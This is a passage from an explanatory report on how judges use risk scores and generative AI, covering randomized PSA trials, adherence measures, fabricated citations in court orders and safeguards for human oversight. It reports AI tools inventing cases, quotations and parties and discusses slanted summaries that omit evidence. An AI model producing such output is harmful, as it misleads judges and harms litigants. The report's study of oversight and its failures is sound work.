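The results of the Dane County trial look very different from the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained on New York cases could have cut both crime and jailing. But their model was far more complex than the PSA's short table of points. The PSA's recommendations in Dane County also depended on the local grid, which turned a score of 5 into a recommendation for cash bail. With the same scores, a more lenient grid would have led to less unnecessary bail but more releases that ended in an arrest.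 The trial therefore tested the county's policy as well as the PSA's predictions.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it was also harsher than the judge. That result has little bearing on current AI, because Llama 3 is now an old model and the researchers gave it only the facts that go into the PSA, without the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said.

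They also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. That rule would have prevented about one wrong decision in every 100 cases.

### A second trial in Utah

The team ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, and Imai, Shin and colleagues describe 9,855 first arrests from it. The judges made the first bail decision from a computer file, without a hearing or arguments from either side. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA. Any effect of the PSA therefore came from the judges' own reading of it, so the doubt about the lawyers in Dane County does not apply here.

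The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see the recommendation imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases, compared with about 72% for judges who could. Across all cases, release without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24% when judges could see the recommendation, whereas in Dane County the overall rate had not changed.

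These judges rejected most of the score's lenient recommendations, even though they had only a thin file and heard no arguments. With so little information, they may have wanted to be cautious, knowing that a later hearing could change the decision.

### What an adherence rate shows

An adherence rate can be misleading because it counts every case in which the decision matches the recommendation, including those in which the judge would have made the same decision without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the Dane County trial who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), however, the decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases in which the judge did not see it and 75.5% of cases in which the judge did.

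Even the 70% overstates how closely the judge's assessments of individual cases matched the PSA's. In the group without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds in 75% of cases, and the PSA would have recommended them in 64%. Two sets of random decisions made at those rates would agree about 57% of the time, because both would consist mostly of signature bonds.

A better measure is how often the tool wins when it and the judge disagree. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe a simple model of this. The judge first has a decision in mind. If the recommendation matches, nothing changes. If it doesn't match, the judge switches to the recommendation with some probability, which they call responsiveness. The adherence rate is then:

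adherence = agreement without the tool + (disagreement without the tool × responsiveness)

In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% when shown it. The increase of 5.6 points is about 19% of the 30.1% of cases in which the judge disagreed without the tool, so the judge deferred to the tool in roughly one disagreement in five. The same calculation for Utah gives about one in ten.

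| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analyzed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| How the judge decided | Hearing with lawyers | Computer file only |
| Agreement when the judge did not see the PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement when the judge saw it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Increase | About 6 points | 6 points |
| Share of disagreements in which the judge gave way | About 19% | About 10% |

The PSA raised agreement by nearly the same amount in both places, even though their adherence rates are far apart. Comparing only the adherence rates would make the PSA seem much more influential in Dane County than in the other place.

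The last row depends on the model's assumption that seeing a recommendation never pushes a judge away from it. If it sometimes does, the figures in the table would be net changes, and the true number of decisions that moved toward the PSA would be higher. The Dane County estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the real increase in agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

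Most courts have no figure for how often judges would match the tool's recommendation without seeing it. In Malaysia, judges followed the sentencing tool's recommendation about a third of the time, but this doesn't show how much the tool influenced them. It had no net effect on agreement if they would have given the same sentence in a third of cases anyway, but a large one if they would have done so in only a tenth.

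### Unequal overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Courts introduced most risk tools without a randomized trial, so researchers usually rely on court records. Studies of these records provide weaker evidence about the tools' effects, because other things may have changed when a tool was introduced. But they cover many judges over several years, and they show who benefits when judges depart from the tool's advice.

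A Kentucky law that recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants made lenient decisions much more common. But Pruss summarizes an earlier study by Albright, which found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This increased racial disparities in release, even though defendants with the same risk level received the same recommendation.

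Pruss adds that the total number of releases did not rise. This could be consistent with the increase in lenient decisions. Some people who have to pay bail pay it and go home, so a judge can stop requiring money from them without changing who is in jail.

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges frequently departed from the tool's recommendations. A defendant's age, marital status, job and race helped predict these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences. According to Pruss, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same risk score.

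Pruss notes that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. Youth generally raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the tool may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that a long sentence would be wrong.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, while reoffending would have risen slightly. They had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were in fact imprisoning the more dangerous people at each score, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation showed.

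### Effects that fade

The Virginia tool's influence on judges shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this decline as evidence against automation bias, since judges who were gradually handing over their decisions should have followed the tool more each year. The decline is also evidence, at least for this kind of tool, against the prediction that judges will lose skill and then rely on the tool more.

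A similar reversal happened much faster in a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

Researchers who measure a new tool only in its first weeks could therefore overestimate its lasting effect. The decline may occur because judges pay attention to a new policy while trainers and managers are watching, then return to their habits. Judges may also remember released defendants who committed crimes but never learn which detained defendants would have been harmless. A court that wanted the tool to reduce detention would see the decline as a failure, while a court worried about judges' independence might welcome it.

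### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

A judge who overrides a score may know something the score leaves out, or she may be reacting to something irrelevant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, tried to distinguish these two explanations by studying 62 judges. The judges received cases at random, so each should have had a similar mix of defendants, and differences in results should reflect the judges' decisions.

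Some of the judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. To find out why, the researchers searched case reports for details the algorithm had not used, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, out-of-state addresses and the views of a pretrial officer. They then trained models to predict the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm and of those who did not. Adding the details improved the predictions for the first group and worsened them for the second. The stronger judges seem to have used this information consistently.

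The two groups also responded to different factors. The stronger judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating features or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

Sixty-two judges is a small sample, and these patterns do not prove what any judge was thinking. Still, the finding is evidence against both requiring judges to follow the algorithm, which would eliminate the good overrides, and praising every override as independent judgment, which would encourage the bad ones. A court cannot determine from its override rate whether its judges are making good or bad overrides.

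### Pennsylvania's unused tool

A tool can also have no effect because judges don't look at it. Pruss invited 86 Pennsylvania judges and interviewed 15, from five counties, and found that judges mostly ignored the sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. She thinks the judges in her sample are probably more likely than most to know about risk tools. If so, other judges in the state may have paid even less attention to this one.

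Before the launch, outside researchers audited the tool's accuracy and fairness. They also projected that counties would order presentence reports more consistently, assuming that courts ordered a report whenever the tool suggested one. The researchers may have been right about the tool's predictions, but they could not tell from the audit whether judges would use them.

A tool can cause problems even if judges ignore it. Pruss notes that this one may have created extra work for probation departments and lengthened the time defendants spent in jail before trial.

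### What the reviews conclude

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research from 2010 to 2025 and conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, from the policy research organization RAND, also reports small effects, with cash bail and detention largely unchanged because judges frequently ignore the advice. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports a finding by the Data Collaborative for Justice that judges in New York City also do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

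The older studies are less uniform than this suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. They call this reduction small, but if half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail or prison, it would lower the share to about 39%, or about 11 fewer people in every 100. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk tool are also often trying to reduce their jail population in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole reduction.

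In a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That rate is close to the increases in Dane County and Utah, though the participants had no real defendant in front of them.

The conclusion that effects are modest seems well supported for the tools in these studies. The conclusion about over-reliance is harder to establish, because judges could use advice poorly even if its average effect is small. The best test would be how judges respond when the advice is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied errors in calculating Maryland's state sentencing guidelines and found that they influenced the sentences judges gave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite that study as evidence of anchoring among human judges, but they do not weigh it when they discuss over-reliance on algorithms. Sentencing guidelines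 are not a risk score, but the study shows that American judges can follow a wrong number when the system around them gives it enough weight.

### How an average can hide dependence

Suppose ten judges would each agree with a tool 70% of the time without seeing it. When the court introduces the tool, nine of them ignore it, and the tenth stops thinking about the cases and copies every recommendation. The court's average agreement rises only from 70% to 73%, which looks harmless even though the tool now determines the outcome for every defendant in the tenth judge's courtroom.

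The published results of the Dane County trial cannot reveal a pattern like this because they do not compare one judge with another. Raji and Liu state that only one judge took part in the study they examined, but the final report refers to more than one commissioner (the county's judicial officer for these hearings). The research on Virginia and on the 62 judges suggests that differences between judges are common. Pruss also cites work showing that judges in Virginia varied widely in their attitudes to the tool and in how often they followed it.

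The average can also mask differences between kinds of case. In Dane County, the share of signature bonds stayed level overall but fell by 13 percentage points among people with a new-arrest score of 5. One judge whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed accepted the recommendations at either end of the scale and checked the record only for those in the middle. An average over all this judge's cases would combine near-total reliance on the recommendations in some with real scrutiny in others.

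Reporting results for each judge and score range would help, but small numbers of cases make this difficult. A judge with 40 high-score cases could agree with the tool in 36 of them because the judge relied on it, because the defendants had bad records, or by chance.

### Does taking part in a trial change how judges behave?

Raji and Liu argue that the design of a trial can alter how responsive judges are to the tool. They describe three ways this could happen:

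- Judges who see a score in only some cases may ignore it, because they want to treat all defendants alike. They might use it more if it came with every case.
- Judges can act on only so many warnings. If the tool labels a large share of defendants as high-risk, they may start to discount the label.
- Judges who learn that the tool has made mistakes may trust it less.

The first of these matters most for Dane County, where the judge saw the PSA in only half of cases. The judge might also have learned from the even-numbered cases which records led to a high score, and applied that pattern to the odd-numbered ones. Both reactions would make the two groups more alike than a court with the PSA and a court without it, so the trial would understate the tool's influence.

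Imai and colleagues assume that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. They analyzed only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, and found evidence consistent with it. This restriction prevents a judge's memory of a defendant's earlier score from affecting the results, but it does less to prevent a judge's knowledge of how the scoring works, learned from earlier cases, from affecting them.

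Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how different designs could change the results, which shows that the problem is possible but not that it occurred. They point to a design that economists already use, in which researchers randomly vary the share of cases that receive the treatment. In a court, some judges might see the score in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters. If the judges who saw it more often also followed it more readily, a trial in which every judge saw it in half of their cases would be a poor guide to how judges would respond if they saw it in all of them.

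A trial can also exaggerate a tool's influence. One judge interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues often followed recommendations because the court's trainers had asked judges to help researchers test the tool. That judge might have felt freer to disagree once the researchers had gone.

### How few tools and countries the evidence covers

Both randomized trials tested the PSA in US bail decisions. The Virginia and Pennsylvania studies cover sentencing, but the tools they examine are also fairly simple scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies have covered only a few tools in a few, mostly American settings. Their review mainly covers work in English, so they may have missed studies in other languages.

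There seems to be no published randomized trial outside the United States of how a risk score changes judges' decisions, including for RisCanvi, a risk assessment instrument used in Catalonia, Spain. Even if officials there usually agreed with RisCanvi, measuring its effect would require a comparison with what they would have decided without it.

Results from America may not carry over to countries where judges face different pressures. An American judge who ignores the PSA usually doesn't have to answer to a superior, but a judge in Jiangsu, China, who rejects the software's figure may have to justify that decision to senior judges. The modest effects in Dane County and Utah are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a similar score would affect decisions in Jiangsu.

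## What happens when judges research and draft with generative AI?

Generative AI has put invented cases, quotations and even parties into court rulings. Appeal courts' responses have ranged from assigning a new judge to changing nothing. These errors are easy to catch, but a slanted summary is much harder to detect because every sentence in it may be true.

A judge who uses a risk score still has to decide which facts matter, what the legal question is and how to justify the answer. An AI-generated summary or draft can do much of this for her. Suppose a tenant stopped paying rent in January after the heating failed. One accurate summary might start with the unpaid rent and mention the heating in its last line, which makes the case look like a debt. Another, equally accurate, might start with the six weeks without heating, which makes it look like a landlord's failure to make repairs. Rulings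 drafted from these two summaries would probably discuss different law.

A judge who adopts a draft publishes its reasons as her own, so readers can't tell who did the reasoning. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, faced this problem in February 2026. According to *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Edith Jones noted that a trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a case on Texas election law, but she was not certain it was the case before her. JetStream, a company that advises on AI, replied that the judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had run the evidence through AI only after writing his opinion, to compare the results. If so, any suspicion that AI did his reasoning was unfair, but readers could not have known that from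 the opinion alone.

### The Mississippi restraining order

In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, such as "critical race theory," and said without evidence that three institutions had already canceled programs. The order also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist."

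In an October letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket," the court's record of filings in the case. That use is close to summarizing, which many courts' guidelines accept. The names of the parties are among the easiest facts to check. According to the letter, someone posted an early draft by mistake before the usual review in chambers.

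Two days after the order, the state's lawyers pointed out errors in it. The court then replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first version to the docket as a superseded order. Wingate wrote that he had not wanted anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite the flawed draft in future cases. His concern was reasonable, but a clear label on the old order would have addressed it. He also wrote that the docket recorded the replacement, while the appeal court complained that he had made it without explanation. Both can be true, because a docket can record a change without giving the reason for it.

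The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) had repeated the site's report that some cases did not seem to exist. In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer. The injunction nevertheless incorporated the corrected order by reference, so the nonexistent case became part of the new ruling.

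*Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, includes long extracts from the appeal judges' opinion. The judges wrote that the problem came to light at oral argument. That was more than a year after the news report. The problem also weakens Wingate's explanation, because a draft that skipped review could account for the first order, but his chambers had every reason to check the corrected one carefully. His letter does not mention *Cousins*.

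On October 22, 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. Judge Jerry Smith reasoned that an objective observer might doubt the impartiality of the proceedings, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders, so the harsh criticism comes from two of the three judges.

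The state had asked for a new judge partly because of the AI errors, according to News From The States. But *Fitch* is not a clear precedent for removing a judge over such errors alone. Smith also objected to how Wingate handled the correction, and thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent to serve a policy agenda. Smith blamed the legal analysis on the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent." The remark is sarcastic, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether the judge or the AI did the reasoning once a court has admitted that AI helped with a draft.

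The plaintiffs lost the injunction, though they had not caused the errors. They might have lost it anyway, because Smith also rejected the legal analysis. The state could begin enforcing the law seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing, or after the court refused one, according to a plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

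### An intern's research in New Jersey

Three weeks before the Mississippi order, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued a faulty opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Investors alleged that the company's directors and officers had misled them. According to Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the company's lawyers said the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted words that do not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of cases. The invented statements were especially serious because the lawsuit was about what the defendants had said.

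Neals (2025) wrote in his own letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Both his chambers and the law school prohibited this, though the chambers' rule was unwritten. As in Mississippi, someone then posted an unreviewed draft. The errors stayed in the public record for about three weeks, until a defense lawyer wrote to the court.

Neals withdrew the opinion and issued a new one in late August, again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The same outcome could mean that the errors had not mattered or that the first draft had anchored the judge's later view, and an outsider cannot tell which. In a footnote to the new opinion, the court acknowledges that it had issued a preliminary draft by accident. The sentence Neals quotes from the footnote does not mention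 ChatGPT.

The public learned who had used AI, and how, because Senator Grassley asked the judges. On October 6, 2025, he wrote to Wingate about the errors in the Mississippi order (Grassley, 2025) and sent Neals a similar letter. Both judges replied within about two weeks. Their replies are the best evidence of what went wrong, but they are not fully independent. Several sentences are nearly identical, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed," so the judges may have worked from a shared template or had the same adviser.

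Neals now has a written ban, and Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft and attach a printed copy of each cited case. The ban should help with interns who didn't know the rule, but it won't stop those who ignore it. Printing the cases would expose an invented one, because there would be nothing to print. Somebody would still have to read the printouts to catch a real case that the draft describes wrongly.

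The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the guidance as general suggestions that allow judges to experiment with AI and advise them to consider whether to disclose its use. Senator Grassley wanted firmer, permanent rules.

### Judges who used the tool themselves

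The federal judges, Wingate and Neals, could both attribute their errors to a junior person and a skipped review, but an Oklahoma state judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself. An order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Dechert describes the matter as a judicial misconduct investigation, which could have more serious consequences for him than Wingate or Neals faced.

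In Argentina, an appeal court in the province of Chubut set aside a criminal conviction in 2025 after finding that the trial judge's ruling contained a chatbot's message offering him a section of text ready to copy and paste. The appeal court might never have known that he had used a chatbot if he had deleted that line.

When judges do their own research with AI, review by a clerk or colleague gives some protection against errors. But staff may be reluctant to question their boss's work, and many trial judges have few staff.

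### Orders that lawyers write for the court

Invented cases can also end up in a ruling when no one at the court has used AI. American trial judges often ask a lawyer to prepare a proposed order, which they then edit or sign. If the proposed order cites an invented case and the judge signs it without removing the citation, the invented case becomes part of an official decision.

In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California case, several people missed the same mistake. Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog after separating from Leslie Munoz, whose lawyer cited two cases that do not exist. Torres's lawyer did not notice and submitted a proposed order that also cited them, and a family court commissioner signed the order. On appeal, Torres argued that the order relied on invented law. The appeal court held that he had forfeited this argument and left the order in place, according to The Volokh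 Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

The panel fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned judges to verify authorities before signing, the Daily Journal reports in *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* reprint a later order in the case, marked for publication, so the warning may reach well beyond this dispute.

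The forfeiture rule gives lawyers a good reason to check each other's citations and stops a party from saving an error for appeal. But it treats the invented case as a problem only for Torres and Munoz. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026), a column by an attorney at another California appeal court, describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Readers have more reason to trust the citation if they find it in a signed order than in a lawyer's brief.

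Two months later, another California panel reversed a judgment in favor of a man accused of abusing his son. According to Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, the trial judge had copied the man's bogus citations into her ruling despite being warned about them. The appeal court considered this an abuse of discretion. The main difference from *Campos* seems to be that someone raised the problem in time.

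Georgia has had at least three such cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, an appeals court vacated a trial judge's order that relied on nonexistent case law (Akron Legal News, 2025). In June 2026, the state's Court of Appeals called the practice of signing such orders "regrettable" in a case about a school district (Berman, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026).

The third was a murder case in which a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, admitted using AI to draft the trial court's order denying Hannah Payne a new trial. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The Supreme Court also told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared, as Spill's *Georgia High Court Admonishes DA's Office*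 reports. This remedy addresses the cause more directly than a fine does, because the trial judge has to produce the reasons. However, it takes more of the judge's time, and a judge who asked a chatbot for the new draft would recreate the problem.

### A slanted summary leaves fewer traces

Nearly all the failures that have come to light involve invented material. It is easy to look up a case like *Cousins* and find that it does not exist, and the parties are good at catching false statements about themselves. CorMedix's lawyers could check what the company's officers had said, and Mississippi's lawyers knew who had sued the state.

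A slanted summary leaves much less evidence of the error. In the rent dispute, suppose the tenant emailed the landlord four times about the heating, but the AI summary mentions only one email. The judge writes that the tenant "raised the issue" but did not press it. The tenant's lawyer may notice that the ruling ignores three emails, but judges routinely leave out evidence they find unimportant, so the lawyer cannot tell whether this judge gave the emails little weight or never saw them. If the lawyer appealed, the court would probably assume that the judge had considered the whole file.

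The known cases are a poor guide to how often AI affects rulings and which kind of error does the most harm. If newer tools cite fewer nonexistent cases, courts will be embarrassed less often and might conclude that AI influences their decisions less, even if its influence is growing.

### How much does a draft sway the decision?

Researchers could measure how much an AI draft influences judges by giving them the same landlord-tenant case file and randomly assigning each judge a draft favoring the tenant, a draft favoring the landlord, or no draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of judges find for the tenant without a draft, 52% with the draft favoring the tenant, and 30% with the draft favoring the landlord. The 22-point gap between the last two groups would be due to the drafts, since the file was the same. A second test could leave an important document out of an AI summary of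 the file and count how many judges find the document in the file.

There is little evidence of this kind from sitting judges compared with the research on risk scores. The trials of the Public Safety Assessment do not show how judges respond to drafts, because the judges were not given written reasons. A draft could influence a judge more than a score does because it saves more work, or less because the judge can see a bad argument in a draft but not a bad weight inside a score.

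The trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts measured how many cases judges resolved, so it cannot show whether the assistant changed who won. Suttle and Lillis measured how far skilled AI arguments shift a decision, but the judges in their experiment were language models.

Experiments would be easier to run with law students than with judges, though the results might not apply to judges. Students have less experience to help them evaluate a draft, but they also have more time and know they are being observed. A judge on her tenth motion of the day may read the same draft much less carefully.

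### Can a judge check everything?

Courts usually respond to these worries by requiring the judge to verify the tool's output. Barmann, a supervising judge in California, argues in *Don't sign blind* (2026) that after *Campos*, judges share responsibility with lawyers for ensuring that cited law is real. This is a fair demand for citations, since looking up a case takes little time, but other kinds of checking take much longer.

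| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each cited case | Invented cases | Real cases that the draft describes wrongly |
| Read the cited passages | False quotations and misstated outcomes | Relevant cases that the draft leaves out |
| Compare each stated fact with the file | Invented parties, statements and evidence | Evidence that the summary leaves out |
| Read the whole file | Most omissions and slanted descriptions | Anything that a tired reader overlooks |

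Suppose a judge has a 300-page file and reads 60 pages an hour, so reading it all would take five hours. If an AI summary contains 60 factual statements and she takes two minutes to check each one against the file, she finishes in two hours and saves three. But those checks may not reveal what the summary omits. To find that out, she has to read the whole file, so she no longer saves any time.

These numbers are invented, but changing them does not remove the problem. A tool that links every statement in the summary to a page would make the two-hour check faster, but it would not help a judge find a document the summary omits.

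A heavy caseload makes even the quicker checks difficult. If Judge Karin Schwartz, the California trial judge with about 930 civil cases, spent one hour checking one AI-assisted ruling in each case, she would need about 930 hours, nearly half of a 2,000-hour working year. Judges already spend some of their working time on invented authorities in lawyers' and litigants' filings. Oregon's chief justice, Meagan Flynn, said that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases," according to the State of Oregon.

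Judges under that pressure may check only a sample of citations. If a draft has 30 citations and one is false, a clerk who checks five of them has a one-in-six chance of finding it. A second reviewer helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If two clerks each miss one error in five and work separately, both will miss only one in 25. But if they rely on the same citation-checking software, they are likely to miss the same errors. Wingate and Neals both say that their citation checkers contain AI, but that their staff verify the results.

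Checking also requires knowing how the tools fail. Judges in the Northwestern survey reported that AI use was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Three judges, including Rodriguez, founded the Judicial AI Consortium to help fill the training gap. Training can teach judges to look up citations and distrust smooth summaries, but it can't give them more time to check.

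Many judges who work without AI do not have time to read every page. They skim, or depend on a clerk's memo that has omissions of its own, so it would be unfair to compare a judge who relies on an AI summary with one who reads everything. An AI summary may well be better than a hurried skim. That is a reason to let overworked judges use the tool, but a court that gives this reason should not also assure the parties that the judge verifies everything.

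A judge reading 60 pages an hour would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to read a 10,000-page death penalty file. A judge with enough time to do that would have little need for a summary.

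## Which safeguards keep the judge in control?

The safeguard with the best experimental support is having the judge record a provisional view before seeing the tool's output. Most other safeguards, including public registers and appeals, are supported more by argument than by experiments.

Courts usually rely on a weaker safeguard, a rule that a person must make the final decision. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such rules can do harm.

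### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Few cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

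An oversight rule can make things worse, because it lets an agency blame a faulty tool's errors on the person who checks its output. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A judge could similarly take the blame for a risk score that she did not choose and could not check.

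Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS, but upheld the sentence because the score had made no difference to it. Judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them. This criticism is convincing. A court could avoid the contradiction by accepting that scores will change some sentences, and asking whether the tool is good enough for that and whether the judge examined its output.

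Green would keep a human involved but require an agency to justify a tool in writing before adopting it. The agency would also first have to show by experiment that people can oversee the tool, testing it with volunteers and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

### Is human oversight hopeless?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the research mixed and cite studies in which people caught a machine's errors. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively under four conditions. A bail judge, for example, needs the power to depart from the recommendation, enough knowledge to recognize a mistake, enough control over her own attention to act on that knowledge, and the right intentions. A judge who knows that a pending charge has been dropped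 but detains the defendant to avoid bad publicity meets the first two conditions and fails the last.

The Dane County trial and the study of 62 judges, both published since Green's article, suggest that some judges can improve on a tool's advice but others do not, so courts still need evidence about their own judges.

Even an excellent judge sees only her own cases, so she is unlikely to notice that a tool overestimates the risk posed by people with old misdemeanors, but an analyst with 5,000 cases might. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore divide oversight into layers. One person checks individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the system, and a third group enforces the rules. Like Green, Gaube, Langer and colleagues worry that poor design can make people responsible for harm they are unable to prevent.

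Green thinks some design changes are promising, and his critics accept that oversight often fails. They differ mainly on what a court should assume before it has tested its own oversight. Green assumes it will fail, which seems the safer assumption when a mistake could send someone to jail.

### A first view before the output

Software could reduce anchoring by hiding the tool's output until the judge has entered a provisional decision. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can take a shortcut.

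*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several forcing functions on people using AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. The forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than explanations of its advice did.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran experiments closer to a courtroom setting. In one, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Some participants saw its assessment before judging the case, and others judged first. Across the experiments, wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

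Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted pretrial misconduct most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also predicted first, which may help explain why they rarely changed their predictions.

These participants were all volunteers with no real defendant before them. Still, the finding holds across different tasks, and the safeguard may add little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer to read X-rays when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings, but they rated the AI as less useful.

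Judges may not like the extra step. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users in the earlier experiment gave the lowest ratings to the forcing functions that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others. A judge who resents the step could click "release" every time to reveal the score, so a court would have to check whether the first views look genuine.

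Hiding the score from the judge also conflicts with giving it to the defense early enough to check it for mistakes. A court could give both lawyers the score before the hearing and tell them not to mention it until the judge has recorded a view.

Having the judge form her own view first works less well for summaries, because she can't form a view of a file she hasn't read. For a draft ruling, she could read the main arguments and write down who should win, and why, before asking the software for anything. No published study seems to have tested this with judges.

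### Reasons for following the tool

Asking judges to explain why they followed a tool, as well as why they departed from it, would make following it less of a shortcut. It would also give defendants an explanation to challenge when a judge follows a mistaken score.

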